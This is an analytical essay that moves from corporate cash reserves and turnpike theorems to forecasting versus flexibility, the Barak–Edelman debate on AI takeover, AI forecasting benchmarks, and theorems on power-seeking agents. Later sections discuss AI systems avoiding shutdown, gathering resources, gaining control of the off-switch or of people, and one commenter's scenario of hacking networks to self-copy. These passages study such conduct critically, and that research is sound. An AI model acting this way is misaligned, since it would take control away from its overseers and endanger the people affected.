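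The last row of the table matters because managers can waste money that has no fixed purpose. Jarrad Harford found in 1999 that cash-rich firms were more likely to attempt acquisitions, and that these bids destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of cash reserves. Amy Dittmar and Jan Mahrt-Smith estimated in 2007 that investors valued a dollar of cash at only 42 to 88 cents in a poorly governed firm, and at about twice as much in a well-governed one. Bates and his colleagues found no consistent evidence that poor governance explained the long rise in firms' cash holdings, but poor governance can still make a given reserve too large. If managers waste three cents of each idle dollar a year, the company in the example should hold $62 million instead of $150 million.

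The best-known large reserve belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance and investment company that Warren Buffett built. At the end of September 2025 it held more than $380 billion in cash and Treasury bills. In September 2008, when banks urgently needed money, its reserve let it buy $5 billion of Goldman Sachs preferred shares that paid 10% a year and came with the right to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. Buffett has said that Berkshire will always keep at least $30 billion for emergencies. At the rates used above, tax on the interest from the other $350 billion comes to about $3 billion a year. To justify holding that $350 billion, Berkshire would need to gain about $30 billion every ten years from bargains it could not have bought without it.

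### Different goals, the same path

Agents with different goals may gather the same things, even when each knows exactly what it wants. Turnpike theorems, which economists developed to study long-run growth, show when this happens. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published the first version in 1958 and named it after the American toll motorway. On a long journey, driving out of the way to reach the motorway saves time, whatever the destination.

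Suppose an economy starts with only tractors. It can keep a balanced stock of tractors and looms, which grows by 10% a year, or a stock of only one of them, which grows by 5%. Each change in the mix uses up 20% of the stock. A planner who wants as many tractors as possible at the end can keep only tractors throughout, or switch to the balanced stock at the start and back to tractors at the end.

| Years | Tractors all the way | Balanced stock, then tractors |
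|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 30 | 4.32 | 11.17 |

The figures are multiples of the starting stock. Over ten years or more, the planner should use the balanced stock. A planner who wants looms at the end should use it over any period of five years or more, because that planner has to change the mix once anyway. With 30 years to go, both planners therefore hold the same stock until the end, and they would lose nothing by waiting until the last year to find out which goods they wanted.

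The general proof works similarly. Each year with an unbalanced stock reduces the final result by at least 4.5% compared with growth at 10%. The balanced route, after the losses from both changes, reaches 64% of what uninterrupted growth at 10% would give. Ten unbalanced years would leave a plan with less than 63%, so the best plan has at most nine, whether the horizon is 30 years or 300. Roy Radner introduced this method in 1961. It compares the value lost by leaving the path with the value of a simple alternative. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) applied it to an economy whose conditions change over time, where there may be no balanced path. The best plans still stay close to one another for most of the horizon.

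The result requires the horizon to be long compared with the time needed to get on and off the common path. The planner must be able to reach that path from the starting stock, and the goal from the path. The usual proofs also assume there are no increasing returns to scale. If tractors grew faster the more of them there were, it could be best never to switch away from them.

McKenzie's model has no uncertainty, so the planner knows how production will change. The common path is therefore the one that grows fastest under known conditions, and the stock held along it may be quite specialised equipment. The model also has no rivals who could take the stock before the planner reaches the goal.

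The planners in the example differ only in what they want at the end. Other versions of the theorem let a planner benefit from consumption every year, and the common path then depends on what the planner likes to consume. Those versions also usually assume that the planner values next year's consumption almost as much as this year's. Two planners who want different goods every year, such as grain and wine, may follow different paths from the start.

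## Whether flexibility can replace foresight

The turnpike planners could put off choosing between tractors and looms because they knew how both would grow. People who don't know what is coming often hope to put off their choices too. They gather money or some other general resource, wait to see what happens, and then buy whatever turns out to be useful. This plan seems to work without foresight, which is the ability to predict which future will occur, early enough to prepare for it.

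### A forecaster against a holder

Suppose ten futures are equally likely. In each one a different specialised asset pays 100, and the other nine pay nothing. A forecaster picks an asset today. A holder keeps a general resource until everyone can see which future has arrived, then converts it into the right asset at a loss of 30.

The option holder gets 70 every time. A forecaster who is right with probability $p$ gets $100p$ on average, and therefore does better than the holder only if $p$ is above 0.7. A random guess earns 10 on average, while spreading the money over all ten assets earns 10 with certainty.

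The holder's lead depends on being able to act once the answer is clear. If the opportunity closes before then half the time, the holder expects only 35. The forecaster is already in place and loses nothing, so a forecaster with an accuracy of 35% draws level. In general, if the chance of closing is $c$ and the conversion loss is $L$, the forecaster needs an accuracy above

$$p^* = (1-c)\left(1-\frac{L}{100}\right).$$

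| Conversion loss | Never closes early | Closes early 25% of the time | Closes early 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 67.5% | 45% |
| 30 | 70% | 52.5% | 35% |
| 60 | 40% | 30% | 20% |

A forecaster who buys the wrong asset can also usually sell it for something. If it sells for 20, being right 62.5% of the time is enough to match an option holder who always acts in time.

A person can commit in some cases and hold in others. Suppose someone's forecasts are right 70% of the time overall, so always committing only equals the holder's result. If they are 95% sure in half of cases and 45% sure in the other half, and are right about that often, their best plan is to commit when they are 95% sure and hold when they are 45% sure. That earns 82.5 on average, and the extra 12.5 comes entirely from knowing which forecasts to trust.

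### What a flexible plan still has to predict

So far we have assumed that the holder learns the answer for certain. Suppose instead that by the time of the decision the holder can identify the right future with probability $a$. Waiting is then worth $70a$, so it beats committing today only if $a$ is more than 1.43 times $p$. Someone who is right half the time now should wait only if they expect to be right more than 71% of the time later. The decision to stay flexible therefore depends on a forecast of how accurate one's later forecasts will be, and on several other forecasts.

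One thing that still has to be forecast is how much conditions may vary. If a single future had a 75% chance, someone who always built for it would earn 75 on average and beat someone who kept options open, with no skill beyond knowing how common that future is. The range of outcomes also determines how much to hold in reserve. The company that kept $150 million in cash chose that amount because it expected its needs to have a standard deviation of $100 million. If the true figure were $200 million, the reserve would run out 23% of the time instead of 7%.

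The holder must also predict which resources will stay convertible. If the resource can become the right asset in only six of the ten futures, its expected value is 42. The conversion loss may also be largest when everybody wants the same thing, as with face masks in 2020. If the loss is 30 in seven futures and 90 in the three that bring a shortage, the expected value is 52. Someone who measured the loss only in ordinary times would expect 70.

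A firm that waits often loses the chance to invest because a rival moves first, which is called pre-emption. Suppose the market has room for one firm, and five rivals each build for a different future without knowing which will arrive. Half the time, one of them will have built for the future that arrives, so the option holder expects 35. Each rival expects only 10, but together they halve the holder's value. With nine such rivals, the holder expects 7 and would do better to build for the one future they left out.

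Finally, the holder has to predict whether the feedback that arrives while waiting will be informative. A trial no better than a coin flip added nothing to the staged project, but here a holder who waits for useless feedback and then converts blindly earns 7, compared with 10 for guessing at the start. Frequent feedback can also mislead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives two reasons why skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. People get little practice at questions that take many years to resolve, and a habit that works over weeks, such as expecting slow change, may fail over decades. A technology that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year gains less than a tenth of a percentage point a month, on average, in its first year, but has 64% after six years. A holder who waits for a clear sign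 in the monthly figures may see it only after the good opportunities have gone.

### Chaos and long-range plans

The same comparison helps with a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that a very capable AI system could take control from people by planning years ahead in ways that nobody could follow. Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that such plans would give it little advantage.

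They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, whose results people can judge on their merits, from long-term strategies, which nobody can judge until someone has carried them out. They accept that AI may far surpass people at short-term goals and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a system that plans over years. But its opponents would be people equipped with short-term AI tools, and it would beat them only if lacking a long-term planner of their own put them at a severe disadvantage.

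Barak and Edelman doubt this because prediction gets harder for everyone the further ahead they look. At short range, a sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin. Further out, both get worse until neither beats a rule of thumb, such as predicting the average weather for the time of year. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to work in the "Goldilocks zone", on questions too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that effort is wasted.

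Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow by a constant factor in each period, show why extra skill helps less and less. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely offsets about ten doublings, which extends the useful forecast by about 20 days. The next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement. Barak and Edelman claim only that companies and countries are similarly sensitive to small differences, not that they meet the mathematical definition of chaos.

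Their evidence about people comes from Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

In its critique of the essay, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the research group AI Impacts offers another explanation, which is that leaders also need skills such as charisma. Suppose success depended equally on twelve unrelated traits, and companies picked people three standard deviations above average on the total. Those people would average about 0.87 standard deviations above average on each trait, close to the Swedish figure for large companies, even though intelligence mattered as much as any other trait. The scores also come only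 from people, so they cannot be used to judge how much a much larger advantage would help. AI Impacts also objects that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and concludes that chaos makes a superior planner's advantage smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

Barak and Edelman's argument is about forecasting. Far enough ahead, a person and a far more capable system would both have an accuracy near 10% and earn about 10. But both could instead hold a general resource, and the argument doesn't show that they would be equally good at using it. Suppose a company identifies the right future 80% of the time, loses 30 in conversion and finds the opportunity gone half the time. It would earn 28 on average. A faster system that identifies the right future 95% of the time, loses 20 and comes too late only 20% of the time would earn about 61, without having predicted anything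 far ahead.

Barak and Edelman would reply that the company will have AI tools too, and with these it could match the faster system in identifying the future and converting the resource. It might still be slower, since a person has to approve each step. If it comes too late 35% of the time, its expected payoff is about 49. People may refuse to deal with the system that needs no approval, or may demand better terms. If that raises the system's conversion loss from 20 to 40, its expected payoff is about 46. The outcome depends on whether the delay from human approval reduces the payoff more than distrust of a system that acts without it, and chaos affects neither the delay nor the distrust.

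### Whether growth escapes the limit

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected in a comment on the essay that it misapplies chaos theory. Long-range forecasts become useless in systems that stay within fixed bounds. The temperature on a given day next year will fall within a familiar range, but today's weather doesn't help predict where in that range. Resources and technology have no such bounds on the scale that matters. Physics must eventually limit them, but economic growth has continued for a long time without settling down, and Kosoy thinks humanity is far enough from the limits to leave a better planner plenty of room.

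Suppose two holders start with equal amounts. One grows by 5% a year and the other by 2%, in logarithmic terms, and each also moves at random with a volatility of 20%. The faster grower has a 54% chance of being ahead after one year, 70% after 25 years and 86% after 100 years. The expected lead from faster growth increases in proportion to time, while the spread of the random differences increases only with the square root of time. It therefore becomes easier to predict who will have more as the horizon lengthens, whereas weather becomes harder to predict further ahead.

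If the faster holder keeps its growth advantage for only ten years, and the two then grow at the same rate, its chance of being ahead after a century falls back to 54%. Kosoy's point therefore also depends on rivals not copying whatever makes one holder grow faster.

Barak answered that the future can be split into a part that a simple rule predicts and a part that is noise in the long run. Growth may belong to the first part, but then a simple rule is enough to predict it. He added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, and mentioned theorems to that effect. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts fifteen yes-or-no events and gets each right 90% of the time. If a plan depends on whether most of them happen, the forecaster will get that right about 80% of the time. An intricate plan resembles one that depends on whether the number of events that happen is even, which the forecaster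 will get right only 52% of the time because a single mistake reverses the answer.

Kosoy replied that the world contains processes on many timescales, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the fast ones, forecasting the broad outline and leaving the details for later. Suppose the ten futures in the comparison fall into two groups of five, and each group has an asset that pays 85 in any of its futures. A planner who can name the right group 90% of the time, and knows nothing more, expects 76.5, which beats the holder's 70. So Kosoy is right that a planner can use long-range foresight without knowing the exact future. For this to work, there must be an asset that suits the whole group, and the planner has to know which features of the world change slowly.

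Forecasts of AI partly support both of them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions mostly held up, and Nardo credits success of this kind to people who extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs. The predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. This matches the division Barak described, in which a simple rule predicts the growing quantity and forecasts of other things have little success.

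But knowing which simple rule to use took skill. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the last 18 months of AI progress were underestimated most by the general public and by superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the people with the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as Todd says he did. One fast-growing field over a few years is weak evidence about long-range planning in general, but it fits the objection that good rules of thumb are hard to find.

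Kosoy's argument supports holding resources more than it supports forecasting. If resources can keep growing, a holder with twice as much gets 140 where another gets 70, and neither needs to know which of the ten futures is coming. The argument also makes a long-range advantage easier to explain. Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures cannot explain it. Gathering resources does not qualify, because anyone can check each month how much an agent has. People could gather resources using short-term tools, and they could also notice a system that was doing so.

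### Simple plans with quick feedback

Another commenter accepted the essay's premise for the sake of argument. The commenter argued that a highly capable system with no advantage in long-range planning would instead make simple short-term plans where it did have an advantage, such as using its engineering skill to break into computer networks and copy itself onto them.

Control of this kind can succeed where prediction fails. AI Impacts notes that nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. A pinball player can't plan for a ball that will bounce more than a few times, but can react faster or aim for the parts of the table where the ball behaves predictably. Control works only if the corrections are frequent and strong enough. Suppose wind pushes a boat a kilometre a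 day in a random direction. A navigator who sets a course and then sleeps for 100 days will typically be about 10 kilometres off. One who checks the position every day and can sail a kilometre back will never be more than a kilometre off, even without a weather forecast.

This objection is strong because it shifts the focus to short tasks, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. But the agent would be following the option holder's plan and would have the same requirements. It needs feedback that shows whether each step worked, and it needs the opportunity to last while it tries. Suppose it makes up to ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. If failures have no consequences, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting somebody who stops it for good, the chance falls to 34%.

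Barak answered that defenders would be looking for the same weaknesses with the same tools. Attackers would try to exploit each flaw and defenders to fix it, as they do today, and better AI would strengthen both without necessarily favouring either. Kosoy replied that people may struggle to tell their tools exactly what to defend. Engineers can in principle prove that a program behaves as specified, but writing the specification can take enormous effort, and the proof fails if the hardware has a flaw that the formal model left out. Outside software, such as in protecting against a dangerous germ, there may be nothing to prove. They disagree about which side gains more from the same short-term tools, and the unpredictability of the distant future does not settle that.

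### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

When Barak and Edelman wrote, language models could not compete with good human forecasters, but that has changed. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He collected their predictions and found them no more accurate, in Harford's summary, than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Superforecasters did much better and became the standard for testing AI.

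Most tests of forecasting use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but were significantly worse than a group of superforecasters.

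The next results came from ForecastBench, a test whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model of October 2024 scored 0.117 and the best model a year later scored 0.102, where lower is better. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026 it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

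Two objections weaken that claim. The first is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the difference in questions since then. Good Judgment complained in *Not So Fast* that AI had caught up with a frozen human score. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute lists the same problem. The second objection is that forecasters can score well on the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets by copying the market's price. Dominus (2026) observed in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current price, and calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the site in August had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

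*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, all forecasting at the same time. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, well within the range of chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. People still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the ten best.

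In September a bot also won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, reported that its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup's scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which suits a bot that can revise its forecasts at any hour. Still, de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks the best models are close to matching the best people, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He has been working with one of the AI forecasting companies.

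These scores put good forecasters, human or AI, above 70% on many questions. Someone who is always 88% sure and right 88% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.11. But most of the questions have two possible answers instead of ten, some are easy, and the cup's horizon is four months. A planner facing a question like that should often commit at once.

Estimates of how much further forecasting can improve are guesswork. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports and films by only 3% to 6%. Reeves suspects that the remaining uncertainty is mostly irreducible chance. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, and that professional forecasters have already removed about three times as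 much uncertainty from Metaculus questions as the markets removed from sports. Using rough analogies, including one with chess, he guesses that for events that do happen and that today's markets put at 50%, the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62%.

If such a forecaster were 62% sure on every question, it would still do better to hold and take 70. But a forecaster who knew the answer to 24% of the questions and had no idea about the rest would also average 62%, and it would earn about 77 by committing on the questions it knew and holding on the others. If the opportunity closed early more than about 11% of the time, even a forecaster who was 62% sure on every question would do better to commit. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore matter a lot when the window is short, but little when it is long.

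Better short-range forecasts also help the holder. Suppose they raise the accuracy of a forecast made today from 50% to 60%, and of one made at the time of conversion from 80% to 95%. The expected payoff from committing now rises from 50 to 60, and the expected payoff from holding rises from 56 to 66.5. According to the Hindustan Times, a superforecasters' forecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a holder can check every day whether the window is closing.

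Long-range strategy needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a planner took a given action, and these tests mostly leave them out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI systems still trail the top superforecasters. The institute is studying conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

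Other people's reactions make conditional forecasts harder. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Brenner, a former American intelligence official, points out that carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but governments respond to one another's moves. He gives this, along with missing and false data, as a reason AI won't end intelligence surprises. The 2026 results count against any general claim that AI can't predict politics, but they don't answer this point, because a bot that answers a tournament question rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time until it commits, and rivals who see the commitment then turn half of its successes into failures. Its expected payoff falls from 80 to 40. Someone who keeps the option open gives rivals less to react to, but depends on the same data to know when to commit.

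Forecasts over several years are the other untested kind. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. On the questions they studied, skill still improved forecasts at ten months, so the point where chaos cancels that advantage is further out. Nobody knows how much further, or whether AI systems would extend the range again. AI systems have not been good enough for long enough to have a record over several years, and Alexander mentions only one study of 25-year forecasts, all of them by people. A planner looking decades ahead can still calculate how likely a forecast must be to be right before it is worth acting on. With a conversion loss of 30 and an even chance of being too late, that probability must be above 35%.

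## What the theorems on option-preserving agents prove

The planners and forecasters discussed so far knew what they wanted but not what would happen. With future AI systems, the goals are uncertain too. Some writers argue that this matters less than it seems, because a capable agent would protect itself and gather resources whatever its goals.

### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the claim into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means, such as survival and resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of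 final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined an extreme case, a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected that these fears come from reading human instincts into machines. Bostrom's thesis is about what is useful, not instincts, but it is loose because it doesn't specify how many goals make a "wide range" or how to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the intuition with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They presented the finished version at a conference in 2021.

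### Power as an average over goals

The theorems model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a common model of agents that learn from rewards. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent sees the state and picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. The reward function assigns a reward to each state and serves as the agent's goal. A reward that comes one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with a $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward on average, counted this way.

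Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most that an agent starting in $s$ can collect under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ denotes an average over many possible reward functions.

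The formal definition of power measures what a perfect agent could do. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to two final states that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the right branch has a power of 0.75 for a perfect agent, against 0.67 for the left. A real learner would almost certainly find only one final state on the right, so the right branch is worth 0.50 to it. If that learner sought power in the formal sense, it would choose the right branch, even though it could find more final states on the left.

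### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. Each room has a doorway that leads to a top state and a bottom state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state forever or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the bottom state, because the top state always leads back to the bottom one. Shutdown is a single state with no way out.

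If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.50, the average of one draw. The bottom state of the right room has a power of 0.67, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the bottom state of the left room has a power of 0.58, because the agent can collect the top state's reward only every second step.

These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the average included only the goal of reaching shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore avoid choosing one set of goals. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action.

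If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the start and the doorways don't matter, since the agent passes through them once. There are 120 ways to assign rewards of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 to the other five states.

| Best choice | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| Go right | 56 |
| Go left | 36 |
| Shut down | 28 |

Going right is best in the 48 orders where the 10 is in the right room, and in another 8 where the 10 is in the top left state but the agent does better with the 6 on the right. Shutting down is best in only 28 orders because it leads to just one place where a high reward could be.

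We can prove without this kind of tally that at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms (doorway, top and bottom) makes right the best choice, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. The swap doesn't always work the other way. If the top right state has a reward of 10, shutdown has a reward of 6 and everything else has none, the agent should go right. After the swap, the 10 is in the top left state, which the agent can reach only half the time, so going left would average 5 and the agent should shut down instead.

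When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour going right, they mean that for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour right as favour left. The two counts can be equal. If one of the five states has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, two relabellings favour right, two favour left and one favours shutdown.

### What they proved and what they guessed

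Turner and colleagues proved two main results about optimal agents. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the agent could do after another action, and the agent can't reach either region any other way, then the first action tends to be optimal, however patient the agent is. And an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends not to end up in any particular state it could never leave, such as shutdown, if it could end up in others. For example, in a Pac-Man position where a ghost ends the game if the player goes left, most reward functions make it better to go the other way and survive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

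The second result does depend on patience. An agent that discounts the future also cares about the reward at the doorway, and shutdown has no doorway. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. Shutting down is better than going left if the 0 is at the left doorway or the bottom left state, and worse only if the 0 is at shutdown itself. Shutting down is therefore better in two of these three cases.

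Keeping options open can also waste time. In another example, one action gives access to three final states, while the other leads directly to two of them. The first action gives more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but it is optimal for only a third of goals, because an agent whose favourite state is one of the two gets there sooner by the direct route.

The theorems don't model other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand formally whether or when seeking power takes it from anyone else. The theorems also imply that optimal agents sometimes show restraint. For example, an agent in a room with a vase tends not to break it, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer possible futures. The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts perfectly,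 which real systems rarely do.

### Later and earlier theorems

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, had already proved a theorem about resources. It models a world divided into regions, where an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. If the agent's goal has nothing to do with a region, the agent will generally take the region's resources when they are worth more to it elsewhere than the resources it uses to collect them. Suppose a region holds materials worth 10 to the agent, and collecting them uses up resources worth 3. An indifferent agent takes the materials and gains 7, but an agent that puts a value of 8 on leaving the region alone does not take them. This is closer to Bostrom's worry than the two rooms are, but the harm follows from the assumption that the agent is indifferent to whoever lives in the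 region.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They required only that its decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can switch its decision from one kind of outcome to another. In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die at once, eat an apple or eat a cherry. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying is best in two of the six orders. More generally, if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes can be changed in $n$ distinct ways into a setting that leads to another set, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

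The condition is very broad, though a program that always chooses death fails it. A program that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random satisfies the condition and survives two times in three. That program isn't seeking anything, so "tend to seek power" in the title describes which outcomes programs choose and need not describe a motive.

The result of counting relabellings also depends on what is relabelled. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest, four-fifths of the relabellings favour something other than climbing down. If the rewards instead belong to later screens of the game, and climbing down is the only way to survive, most relabellings favour climbing down. Because the two counts give opposite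 predictions, a count is little use for prediction until someone has shown that it counts the right things. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents retargetable over outcomes both more useful and more worrying than agents retargetable only over actions.

Turner and Tadepalli also offer a reason why the tendency might grow as AI improves. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the game's first room, so it can't learn from rewards outside that room. An algorithm that explores better can learn to go wherever the reward is. They speculate that training methods become more impressive largely by becoming more retargetable, and that this would eventually give trained agents a tendency to seek power in the real world.

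Neither paper models how training chooses a goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) partly addresses this by considering all the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

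Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down. The agent visited none of the states it can now reach during training, so swapping the rewards of those states produces another goal that fits the training just as well. If the agent can reach and keep returning to $n$ states other than shutdown, at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals make it avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

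A state counts only if the agent is patient enough. In the model, shutdown gives its reward once, while a state the agent can stay in gives its reward at every step, and these repeated rewards have to make up for the delay in reaching a distant state. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the limit is over 400.

Two of their other assumptions matter more. The first is that no reward is negative. An agent that loses a point at every step does best to shut down at once, and developers often use such a penalty to teach agents to finish quickly. The second is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Those goals include very odd ones, such as running to the end of the level unless a certain colour appears on the screen, but the CoinRun agent learned a simple one.

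### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe need the third claim, and he argues that the theorems don't establish it.

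Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about shutdown. If a system already wanted to take over, a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it wanted to take over. The formal meaning of power doesn't help either, since it is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which a system devoted to saving whales would also want. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

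Defenders can answer that an agent need not value control for its own sake. People who can switch it off stand in the way of almost any goal, so it has a reason to get control of the switch, or of the people. This is a good reply, but its force depends on how much reward the agent gives up to gain control. The theorems are only about how many goals favour avoiding shutdown, not how strongly they favour it. Suppose an agent can stay in any of three states other than shutdown, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Avoiding shutdown is then better for 75% of goals. If resisting people lowers its reward by 0.3 a step, the figure falls to 45%. With nine other states, the same penalty reduces it from 90% to 60%. A tendency to avoid shutdown may therefore shrink or disappear when the agent has to give up reward to resist people.

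The second objection is that, by the same count, a simple change to the environment would remove the danger. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. All it can do there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, the highest reward in the two-room example falls there in 96% of relabellings. Anyone who trusts the count should conclude that most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, and that building a Dreamland would make AI safe.

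Nobody believes this, presumably because an agent would see that the 100 states are much alike and value them about equally. Dreamland would then be no more attractive than shutdown, and with the rewards used above, Dreamland would be best in only 28 of the 120 orders. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this answer gives up the method. If the number of states inside Dreamland is weak evidence of how attractive it is, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is also weak evidence of how attractive shutdown is.

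The best reply is to count only outcomes that goals are likely to tell apart. The same restriction applied to general resources, where extra uses added nothing if they were always worth the same. The outside world offers far more outcomes that an agent might value differently than counting sheep in a room does, so the tendency to avoid shutdown remains. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's general thesis.

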